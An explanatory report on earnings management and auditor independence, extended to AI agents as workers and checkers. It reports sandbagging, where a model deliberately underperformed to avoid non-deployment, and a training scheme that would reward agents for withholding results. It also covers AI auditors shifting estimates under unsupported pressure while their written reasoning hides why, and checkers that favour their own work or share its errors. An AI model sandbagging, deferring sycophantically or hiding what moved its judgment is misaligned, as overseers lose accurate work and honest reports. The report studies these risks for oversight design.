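Errors in estimating discretionary accruals could explain some of what remains. Suppose a company really earns 100 every year, but the model wrongly estimates its discretionary accruals at +5 one year and −5 the next. Its estimated profit without them goes from 95 to 105, so the accruals seem to offset the change exactly. The company appears to smooth its earnings heavily, and investors can predict those earnings easily because they really are steady. Tucker and Zarowin say they cannot rule out measurement error, and their test also assumes that share prices reflect the available information efficiently.

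Both sides may be right about the companies they studied. Leuz and colleagues suggest that American managers may use their discretion to inform investors because investors there are well protected, and that managers elsewhere may not. On that view, smoothing is more likely to inform investors where managers have less to gain by hiding something.

### What an agent would need in order to smooth

To smooth its results, an AI agent would need to remember earlier periods, face repeated targets, control when results appear, and gain something by holding them back.

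Agents with memory are no longer unusual. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes personal agents, such as Manus and OpenClaw, that work for the same user over many tasks. Some agents can also influence the timing of their results. In CoffeeBench, GPT-6 Astra turned down orders to protect a profit it had already recorded. But Sugiura and colleagues gave the agents one target and closed the books once (with a revaluation of stock in some runs), so the agents had no later period to save for. Ling and colleagues did use repeated targets, but an agent couldn't keep them low by performing worse.

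It is harder to see what an agent would gain by holding back. According to Su, current products do not allocate resources to agents based on their past results. Su proposes that they should, using performance reviews to help decide which model an agent runs on, how much computing it can use and what it may do without permission. Such reviews could reward good work, but if they also raised the standard for the next period, an agent would have a reason to hold back.

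Agents may not respond to such rewards the way employees do. In 240 runs with two models, Su found that adding incentives to the instructions had no detectable effect on how often agents completed their tasks. This result is weak evidence about smoothing, because the agents had nothing to gain from doing worse.

Training could reward an agent for moving results between periods even if its instructions don't. Suppose developers score an agent on how many targets it meets over three periods, and each target is the highest result so far. If the agent could achieve 120, 80 and 100, delivering as much as it can each time would score 1. Saving 20 from the first period for the second would give it 100 in every period and a score of 3, so training would favour saving. If developers trained the agent on each period separately, it would get no credit in the first period for making the second target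 easier to meet.

### Agents that underperform on purpose

No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents save results for later periods or do worse to keep future targets low. The closest evidence comes from tests of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes one such test. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance human progress through mathematics research. They also told it that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse with the second statement than without it, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

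This shows that a model can hold back when a good result has a bad consequence later. But the researchers stated the consequence outright and tested a single threshold, so the model did not have to learn from experience that good results raise targets. Models might also hold back during training to influence what they learn, a possibility that Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) examine in *Exploration Hacking*.

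A direct test could use an agent that fills orders for a wholesaler over eight months. The experimenter sets how many orders arrive each month, such as 120 in the first, 80 in the second and 100 in the third. The agent has time to fill them all, but any order it doesn't fill carries over to the next month. It runs the business many times under each of four target rules, and its instructions explain how the target works.

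| Rule | Monthly target | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No target | None | How many orders the agent normally leaves |
| Fixed target | Always 100 | Whether it saves orders for slow months |
| Target depends on results | The most orders filled in any earlier month, but at least 100 | Whether it holds back to keep targets low |
| Target rises on a schedule | Copied from a run in which results set the target | Whether higher targets alone explain the change |

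The agents under the last two rules would face the same targets, but only one group could influence them. If that group left more orders unfilled, it would probably be doing so to keep its targets low. The experimenter could also erase the agent's notes between months in half the runs, to see how much the behaviour depends on memory.

The last month provides another check on whether an agent held orders back on purpose. If it did, and it knows the test is ending, it should now fill them because it has no future target to protect. An agent that was merely slow or careless would probably still leave some unfilled.

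The experimenter would know how many orders the agent could have filled. The agent would also send its owner a short monthly report, which would show whether it was hiding anything. If it reported 100 orders filled and 20 held over, the owner could see that 120 had come in that month.

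## How human auditors behave when the client is under pressure

A company's auditor can object to an estimate or a sale that exists mainly to reach a target. But the company pays the auditor, may also buy tax advice or consulting from the auditor's firm, and can switch to another firm, so objecting puts that income at risk. An auditor who gives way risks a lawsuit, a fine and a damaged reputation, but only if somebody later finds the problem.

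Outside audits of food safety, pollution and carbon credits work in much the same way. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every market they know of.

### Correcting or waiving an error

Suppose the lamp firm's auditor finds new evidence that bad debts will come to $3,000, not $1,500. The auditor proposes an adjustment that would turn the $500 profit into a $1,000 loss. The manager can record the adjustment or object to it, arguing that the original estimate was reasonable or that the difference is too small to matter. If the auditor gives in, the firm publishes the $500 profit. Accountants call this waiving the adjustment, and readers of the accounts seldom learn that it happened.

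*Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* (Yim, 2013) models the auditor's choice as a comparison of two costs. Insisting on an adjustment costs the auditor X, which includes weeks of negotiation, research to support the demand and the risk of losing the client. Tolerating a misstatement of size *a* costs (*k*/2)*a*² in expected legal liability. The auditor insists if X is at most (*k*/2)*a*².

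If *k* is 2, the expected liability is *a*². Suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 16 for an ordinary client, and between 0 and 32 for a client the auditor is more afraid to lose.

| Size of misstatement | Expected liability | Chance of adjustment, ordinary client | Chance of adjustment, valued client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 13% |
| 3 | 9 | 56% | 28% |
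| 4 | 16 | 100% | 50% |

Auditors usually let small misstatements stand, and they allow valued clients more leeway on misstatements of every size. A manager also risks little by trying to report a borderline figure. Yim notes that companies rarely suffer any serious consequence when an auditor disallows one, because the adjustment only corrects the figure to what it should have been.

Some of the best evidence on real negotiations comes from the survey of 253 experienced auditors whose recollections appeared earlier. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked auditors at one of the five largest firms to describe clients who they believed had tried to manage earnings. Yim gives the outcomes of the 515 attempts:

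| What the auditor did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Required an adjustment | 44% |
| Accepted that the client had followed the rules | 21% |
| Lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong | 17% |
| Let it pass for another reason, usually its small size | 18% |

The auditors let more than half of the attempts stand, even though they believed the client was managing its earnings. This figure is based on the attempts auditors remembered, so it does not measure how often they resist. Auditors may recall the arguments they won more easily, and they could not recall attempts they never noticed.

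Managers tended to design transactions around precise accounting rules. For example, US rules at the time treated a lease as a purchase if the payments were worth at least 90 percent of the asset's value, so a company could sign a lease at 89 percent and keep the debt off its books. Where a rule was vague, as with bad debts, managers could choose a convenient estimate. Auditors were less likely to demand an adjustment in both situations because they could not point to a clear breach.

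Nelson and colleagues also found that auditors were more likely to require an adjustment if the attempt raised current profit, if the auditors judged the amount material, or if the client was small. Managers who understate profit to build a reserve for a bad year therefore face less resistance. Regulators sometimes punish auditors for allowing such understatement. Yim describes a $2 million fine on Ernst & Young for failing to properly evaluate Medicis Pharmaceutical's reserve for returned products. When Medicis corrected its accounts, it said it had been more profitable over the six years affected than it had originally reported.

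Auditors also waive errors they consider material, meaning important enough to influence a reasonable reader. Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 audit partners for *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*. The partners reported finding material misstatements in about 9 percent of public company audits and 15 percent of private company audits, and they used qualitative factors to justify waiving some of them. Errors can be easier to waive when they offset each other. If one error raises profit by $1,500 and another lowers it by $1,400, the net effect is only $100, although both accounts are wrong. Messier and Schmidt (2018) cite studies suggesting that auditors are more lenient about offsetting errors, even when some are material on their own.

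In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper used audit records rather than auditors' memories. The records were of audits inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Waived adjustments were linked to incentives to meet or beat earnings targets, and to material misstatements in the accounts. In the year after a waiver, auditors tended to do more work, charge more and propose more adjustments. They seem to have recognised the risk, but investors already had the earlier accounts by the time this extra work took place.

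Choudhary and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of proposed adjustments, auditors were less likely to resign from clients for whom they waived more. Waiving may help keep the relationship going. Auditors may also waive more for clients they trust and would not want to leave anyway.

The audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees the audit, can support an auditor in these arguments. *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2012) found that committees with more financial expertise were less likely to let managers waive material misstatements. But committee members can also have a stake in the target. *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements* (Keune and Johnstone, 2015) found that committees with more short-term stock options were more likely to allow waivers when a correction would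 have made the company miss analysts' forecast.

### Consulting fees and reputation

In the 1970s, the US Congress first considered limiting the services auditors could sell to their clients, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. The audit industry denied that consulting income compromised its judgment, and nobody had the data to test this claim until the SEC required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services.

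Frankel, Johnson and Nelson studied the first disclosures of non-audit fees in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002). Companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, and their discretionary accruals were larger in absolute size. There was no such link for other earnings targets. Share prices tended to react worse to the disclosure at companies with higher non-audit fees, which suggests that investors cared about the fees.

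Other researchers soon disputed the result. Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) compared companies with others that had performed similarly and found no systematic evidence that consulting fees compromised auditors. This matters because a company that is growing fast or restructuring may buy more advice and also have unusual accruals, without any favour from its auditor. The absolute size of accruals is also a poor measure of favouritism, because honest write-offs increase it too. Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam (2002) looked at going-concern warnings, in which an auditor states publicly that a client may not survive the coming year. They found that auditors with high consulting fees were no less willing to issue these warnings.

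Audit fees show the opposite pattern from the one suspected for consulting fees. Frankel and colleagues found fewer signs of earnings management at companies that paid more for the audit itself, and Keune and Johnstone found that auditors with higher audit fees allowed fewer material waivers. A higher fee gives an auditor more to lose, but it may also pay for more work. So the amount of money at stake does not by itself predict how lenient an auditor will be.

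Auditors also have reputations to protect. *Does Size Matter* (2000) examines whether local offices of audit firms favour the clients that bring in most of their income. Among companies in financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. Larger clients in general had smaller accruals, which suggests they had less room to manage earnings, although big companies may have steadier businesses. In Yim's model, a large client could have a higher *k*, because its collapse would lead to bigger lawsuits.

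This seems to conflict with the survey by Nelson and colleagues, in which auditors were tougher on small clients. Both findings could be right, because a going-concern warning is public while a waived adjustment is not. An auditor who fails to warn about a company that then collapses will have to explain this to a court and the press. Fear of losing their reputation should therefore make auditors most careful about decisions that outsiders can later check.

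Reputation may also do little to make people look for fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, studied all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing them, and auditors, investors and the SEC were not the main detectors. Access to information and the prospect of money made people more likely to come forward. Reputation seemed to be a weak incentive, except for journalists in big cases.

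### Bias without dishonesty

Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that most bad audits happen because auditors misjudge the accounts without realizing it, rather than because they see the right answer and fail to insist on it. Accounting often leaves room for judgment, and people who would benefit from one answer tend to find the evidence for it more convincing. An auditor who knows the client well, and has only a vague idea of the investors who might suffer, can sincerely come to share the client's view. Each small concession then makes it harder to object the next year, because objecting would mean admitting an earlier mistake.

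If Bazerman and colleagues are right, hiring honest auditors and threatening dishonest ones will not be enough, because people can't be deterred from a bias they don't know they have. The researchers wanted to change the relationship between auditors and clients instead, for example by giving auditors fixed contracts that the client could not end early.

One of the experiments behind this argument used a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Loewenstein and others assigned each participant to one side, gave them the evidence, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Participants on the motorcyclist's side predicted a larger award than those on the driver's side, even though the bias cost them money. The gap was much smaller among participants who learned which side they were on only after reading the evidence. The bias therefore seems to affect how people take in evidence,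 not just what they say about it afterwards.

In another experiment, professional auditors judged several ambiguous pieces of a company's accounting. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that they worked for a different company doing business with it. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30 percent more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules. But these auditors had no reason to be accurate and may have given the answer they thought suited their role, so the lawsuit experiment is better evidence of sincere bias.

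Critics replied that real auditors work with colleagues, reviewers and professional standards. Ronald King (2002) tested part of this argument in a laboratory game. Participants playing auditors trusted managers too readily, as Bazerman and colleagues would predict, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to groups with a shared norm. This suggests that bias depends on the people around the auditor as well as on who pays the fee, though a game with students can't show how strong such norms are in audit firms.

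### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers can rarely compare an auditor's figure with the truth, and companies would not let them assign auditors at random. Duflo and colleagues were able to do both in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's highly polluting factories had had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

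The system already had formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar an auditor who filed false reports.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed four things at once:

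- **Assignment:** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- **Re-checks:** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

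Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as over the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but 59 percent were over it in the re-checks. Auditors placed 73 percent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent in the re-checks.

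This is bunching just on the safe side of a target, and the re-checks show that false reports caused it. If factories had been working to get just under the limit, the true readings would have bunched there too. The re-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who takes no measurements cannot know that a factory is clean, and a figure just under the limit is a safe guess for any client.

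| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Particle readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle re-checks in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between the auditor's reading and the re-check, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported differently depending on who had hired them. Under the reform, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result.

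The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the reformed system than at those in the old one. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It ordered closures or power cuts in under 10 percent of its actions against factories just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of those against factories at ten times the limit. The estimated fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

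Duflo and colleagues can measure the effect of the whole reform package but not of each part, because every factory in the reformed group got all the parts. The separate evidence is best for accuracy pay, which began a year after the other parts. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay started, although something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks helped, because auditors who had recently had a reading re-checked at one factory under the old system became more accurate at other factories under that system. The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment.

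Higher pay alone probably would not have worked, because an auditor nobody checked could have kept the extra money and still invented the readings. The parts also seem to depend on one another. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable to auditors, even with re-checks.

The researchers present the experiment partly as a test of whether auditors can become impartial once their incentives change. But it is a weak test of Bazerman and colleagues' theory of unconscious bias, because someone who writes down a reading without taking a measurement is misreporting deliberately. Financial auditors also work with estimates, which an engineering college can't check by repeating a measurement two weeks later. The experiment is stronger evidence about deliberate misreporting of facts that a second person can check. It lasted only two years, and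 the re-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

### Arthur Andersen's former clients

In Gujarat, the researchers could count false reports because they had true readings. Nobody has an equivalent for company accounts, so researchers have to estimate the number of undetected frauds indirectly. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, did this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) examined those clients with unusual suspicion.

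The estimate assumes that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of the fraud at Andersen's former clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of fraud that people detect in normal times is the rate at which fraud came to light at other companies divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The counts below are calculated from the totals and ratios they report.

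| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged fraud exposed by auditors | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

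Dyck and colleagues consider the first two rows the most reliable, because new auditors would be looking for these problems. They combine the two and estimate that people detect about a third of fraud, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. If some fraud at Andersen's former clients stayed hidden despite the scrutiny, the true detection rate is lower.

Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with those of other auditors on eight measures for 1998 to 2000. They found no sign that Andersen had been a worse auditor, which would have left its clients with more fraud to find. The difference in detection also disappeared between 2004 and 2006, after the extra attention had faded. However, they cite a study that found more earnings management among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which handled Enron, than among clients of other big audit firms in the city.

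A harder problem is that a nervous new auditor might demand corrections to judgments that were reasonable when the old auditor accepted them. This would inflate the estimated share of misconduct that normally goes undetected, especially for corrected accounts. It is less of a problem for the row on fraud exposed by auditors, but that row is based on seven companies.

From these figures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They divided the 3.4 percent of companies whose frauds eventually came to light by the one-third detection rate. But the 3.4 percent comes from shareholder lawsuits, for which the detection rate was 47 percent. Using that rate would give an estimate of about 7 percent. The researchers prefer the lower rate because some of the lawsuits concern matters such as price-fixing, which a new auditor would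 be unlikely to expose. Almost all of the lawsuits end in settlements, without a court establishing that the managers intended to deceive anyone.

### Independence rules after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act tried to protect auditor independence, meaning freedom from interests and pressures that could bias an auditor's judgment in the client's favor. It banned auditors from selling their audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. The client's audit committee, rather than its managers, appoints the auditor, sets the fee and approves any other services, and the committee's members must be independent of management. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audits and can fine or bar auditors.

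Another rule limits the "revolving door," in which companies hire senior finance executives from their own audit firm. *The Auditor to Client Revolving Door and Earnings Management* (Geiger, 2002) points out that Congress adopted the rule despite a lack of research on the practice.

The rules were introduced together, so their separate effects are hard to measure. Stricter auditing could explain the fall in discretionary accruals after 2002, but so could managers' fear of prison. The ban on consulting is particularly hard to judge because researchers never agreed that consulting had made auditors more lenient. Research on audit committees gives some support for putting them in charge, provided that their members understand accounting and don't hold options whose value depends on the next forecast.

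More direct evidence on partner rotation comes from China, which has a similar rule. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used records of audit adjustments there and found that auditors made more adjustments in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner knows that somebody else will soon be looking at the work, an effect similar to that of the re-checks in Gujarat. The new partner may notice problems the old one missed.

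Dyck and colleagues estimate how much fraud the Act would need to prevent to justify its cost. They put the annual cost of fraud in 2004 at $254 billion, compared with about $20 billion for complying with the Act. By their figures, lowering the share of companies that commit fraud from 10 to 9 percent would save about $25 billion a year. They do not show that the Act had this effect, and their estimate of the cost of fraud depends on the 10 percent figure, which is uncertain.

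Under the Act, the company still pays the auditor and its board still chooses one. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Gujarat required factories to change auditors every three years, and auditors there still invented readings. A factory could replace one lenient auditor with another.

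## AI models in the auditor's seat

Many AI models drop a correct answer when a user disputes it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings tend to reward agreement. A model that checks accounts might withstand pressure that influences human auditors, because it earns no fee and has no client to lose, but sycophancy could still lead it to give in. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tests whether sycophancy extends to audit judgments.

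### An objection without evidence

Each model played a senior associate (a mid-level auditor) on the audit of a fictional manufacturer. It saw two years of figures, the amount the audit team expected in one account, and management's explanation for recording less. It then gave its own estimate and decided what to do next, such as escalating the matter to a superior.

In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, and the audit team expected between $1.9 million and $2 million. Wang put every estimate on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the midpoint of the team's range. Here each point is worth $11,000, so an estimate of $1.4 million scores 50. A lower score means a smaller reserve and a higher profit.

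There were six such cases, covering bad debts, obsolete stock and warranty claims. When the models had only management's explanation, their average estimates were between 83 and 100. When management also supplied three supporting documents, such as a signed agreement, the averages fell by 9 to 70 points.

The model then received one message, which said that someone had reviewed its estimate, considered it too high or too low, and wanted the model to reconsider. The message gave no new information. The person was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow senior associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's CFO. A neutral message instead asked the model to confirm or revise its estimate. Wang ran 9,050 of these follow-ups on twelve combinations of model and reasoning level.

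Under auditing standards, a client's opinion is not evidence, so the CFO's objection should change nothing. A partner supervises the work and may fairly ask for a second look, but calling the figure "too high" provides no information about whether customers will pay.

The partner's objection moved estimates significantly more than the neutral message did in nine of the twelve settings. The peer's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. After a correction for testing twelve settings at once, those counts fall to eight for the partner, three for the peer and six for the outside reviewer, so the evidence is weakest for the peer. The CFO had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lower it in any of 252 trials. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials, and the two Qwen settings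 in about a quarter.

The table shows the average change in points for six of the settings. In each cell, the first number is the change after "too high" and the second is the change after "too low".

| Setting | Partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
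| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

Wang added the outside reviewer to find out whether models simply defer to colleagues. They apparently don't, because the reviewer moved estimates at least as much as the peer did. The CFO differed from both in having a stake in the result.

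Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered its estimate in 75 percent of trials when the audit partner called it too high, but in none when the client's CFO used the same words. This is less reassuring for a company that uses a model to check its own agents, because the executive who wants a certain number may be the checker's superior instead of its client. A client might also have more success by sending its objection in the partner's name, since only the job title differed, although Wang did not test this.

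### Models that only move toward caution

The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 often raised an estimate but seldom lowered one for anyone. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning moved their estimates in both directions. Qwen without reasoning tended to lower its estimates whatever the objection, and it changed 40 percent of them after the neutral message, so its results mean little.

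An auditor that only revises its estimates upward can end up ignoring evidence, even if the habit sounds good. GPT-6 Sol at low effort started at 100 when it had only management's explanation and at 71 when it had the documents, for an average of 85.5. When the partner said "too low", the average rose by 14 points, nearly all of the 14.5 needed to return to the audit team's figure. The partner's bare opinion apparently cancelled most of the effect of three documents. Wang did not define a correct estimate, so we can't tell whether the lower or higher figure was better.

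A large reserve can also be dishonest. A manager who wants to save profit for a bad year will tell the auditor that the reserve is too small. When the CFO made this argument, Gemma with reasoning raised its estimate in every trial, by an average of 71 points, and ended well above the audit team's figure. In the bad-debt case, 71 points would move about $780,000 of profit out of the current year. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley found that human auditors also resist such requests less than requests that would raise current profit.

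The models' written explanations would not help much in spotting any of this. Models that changed an estimate usually recalculated it from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected. Someone reading the file later would see a reasoned estimate that happened to agree with the partner. If the partner is meant to check the model independently, that agreement no longer counts as a second opinion. Wang suggests instructing models to treat an unsupported objection as a request for evidence, but has not tested whether this works.

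### Hints of a promotion or a job

In some trials, the partner added that promotions to manager were coming up and the model was the front runner. The CFO instead said that the client would soon be hiring an associate controller and had been impressed by the model's work. Wang compared these hints with small talk of similar length, such as a remark that a team meeting had moved to Thursday.

The hints made models yield less. On average, estimates moved 5.8 points less toward the objection than they did with the small talk, and the share of trials in which the model escalated the matter rose by 41 percentage points. Flattery may partly explain the smaller revisions, because both hints praised the model's work. An early version of the small talk, in which the partner had found the working papers in good order, also reduced revisions. Compared with that version, the hints made a significant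 further difference in only four settings. The increase in escalation is harder to attribute to flattery.

Models reacted much more strongly to the prospect of a job with the client than to the prospect of a promotion from the partner. Claude Opus 5.5 described the job hint as a threat to its independence in every trial and escalated 97 percent of those trials. It never described the promotion that way, and escalated 19 percent of the promotion trials. The accounting profession's ethics code likewise has a section on employment with a client but no similar warning about promotion within the firm. Yet a partner who wants a different number and controls promotions creates much the same conflict.

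The models may therefore be recognising a textbook example, which they have probably seen many times in training, and might miss a threat that no textbook describes. GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, since it called the promotion hint a threat in 99 percent of trials. Recognising the threat didn't always lead to action: Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified the job hint as a threat in 89 percent of trials but escalated only 19 percent.

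### Human auditors told to sign

Lord and DeZoort (2001) ran the classic experiment on people in *The impact of commitment and moral reasoning on auditors' responses*. Faisal (2007) reused their case in Indonesia and describes it in detail in *Tekanan Pengaruh Sosial dalam Menjelaskan Hubungan Moral Reasoning terhadap Keputusan Auditor*. In the case, an auditor has just taken over a client and can't verify that an asset recorded at $2.5 million exists. The auditor proposes writing it off. The client's CFO objects, threatens to change auditors and wants to depreciate the asset over five years, which would leave $2 million on the books after one year.

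One group of participants read only this. A second group also learned that the previous senior auditor advised against any adjustment because none had been made in earlier years. In a third group, the partner agreed that nothing supported the asset but told the participant to do as the CFO asked to keep the client. Everyone then wrote down the balance they would sign off on.

The partner's instruction made auditors more willing to approve the misstated balance, while the colleague's advice had no significant effect. Later results are consistent for instructions from partners but not for advice from colleagues.

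| Study | Participants | Partner's pressure | Peer's pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lord and DeZoort | Auditors, United States | Effect | No significant effect |
| Faisal | 92 accounting students, Indonesia | Effect | Effect |
| Nasution | 70 auditors, Indonesia | Effect | Effect |
| Tsunogaya and colleagues | Auditors, Japan | Effect | No significant effect |

*Essays on Auditor Independence* (Nasution, 2013) suggests that peers matter more in Indonesia because its culture puts more weight on the group. Nasution also tested client pressure on 119 Indonesian auditors and found that those whose client threatened to replace them were more likely to give in. *The impact of social influence pressures, commitment, and personality on judgments* (Tsunogaya, Sugahara and Chand, 2017) found that auditors who felt more attached or obliged to their profession and firm were less likely to give in to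 pressure.

The experiments on models and people applied different kinds of pressure, so they don't establish that models are better than people at resisting clients and worse at resisting peers. The CFO in Wang's experiment only disagreed, while the one in Nasution's threatened to take the work elsewhere. The partners differed even more, because Lord and DeZoort's partner ordered the auditor to accept a figure that both knew to be unsupported, and none of Wang's messages asked a model to do that. Wang did not put human auditors through the same test and warns that the comparison is loose.

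### What a more persistent client might do

Each model in Wang's experiment received a single objection with no supporting argument, which is about the easiest kind to resist. A real client would argue, send paperwork and ask again the next day. Management's documents had already lowered the estimates by up to 70 points before anyone objected, and the models had no tools to check whether those documents were genuine. A client who wants a smaller reserve would therefore do better to produce supporting documents than to complain.

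Models in other roles have deferred to people with an obvious interest in the answer. Wang cites an experiment in which an agent assessing sales leads accepted a sales representative's word over the company's records in nearly every case where the two conflicted. In another, customers persuaded a service agent to make exceptions that its policy did not allow.

Most of the GPT-6 and Claude settings used low reasoning effort, so the results may not show the models at their best. Some evidence suggests that effort matters less than expected. GPT-6 Sol showed the same upward-only pattern whether reasoning was off, low or high, and Gemma gave way to the partner more with reasoning on than off.

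### When the checker resembles the agent

An audit firm and its client at least employ different people. A company could run an agent and its checker on the same model, or on two models from one developer. The checker might then favour the agent's work or repeat its mistakes, even if nobody pressures it.

*Play Favorites* (2025) defines self-bias as a model giving its own output higher scores than equally good output from other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because that text really is better, which makes self-bias hard to establish. One solution is to compare a model's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores for them. Using this comparison, *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference ranging from −38 to +90 percent on one set of questions and from −21 to +56 percent on another. Some models therefore score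 their own answers lower than other judges do, so a company would have to measure the bias of the model it uses.

Other models used as the standard may share the bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which uses three AI judges as its standard, notes that self-preference in agent tasks needs further study. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes a cleaner test. The model judges the same code or action twice, and the experimenter changes only whether the prompt presents it as the model's own earlier work. Quality therefore can't explain any difference in the scores.

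If the label causes the leniency, a company can hide who did the work. That would not help with shared errors, which researchers have measured on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

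Suppose an agent gets 100 questions wrong, and a checker that answers the questions itself gets 50 of them wrong too. The checker will accept the agent's answer whenever both chose the same wrong option.

| How often they choose the same wrong option | Agent's errors accepted |
|---|---|
| 33%, by chance | about 17 of 100 |
| 60%, the average pair of models | 30 of 100 |
| 97%, two closely related Llama models | about 49 of 100 |

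A checker from another company would help less than one might hope. After controlling for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. In a second collection of 349 models, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added a further 8. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones. An old model checking a newer one may therefore reject correct work.

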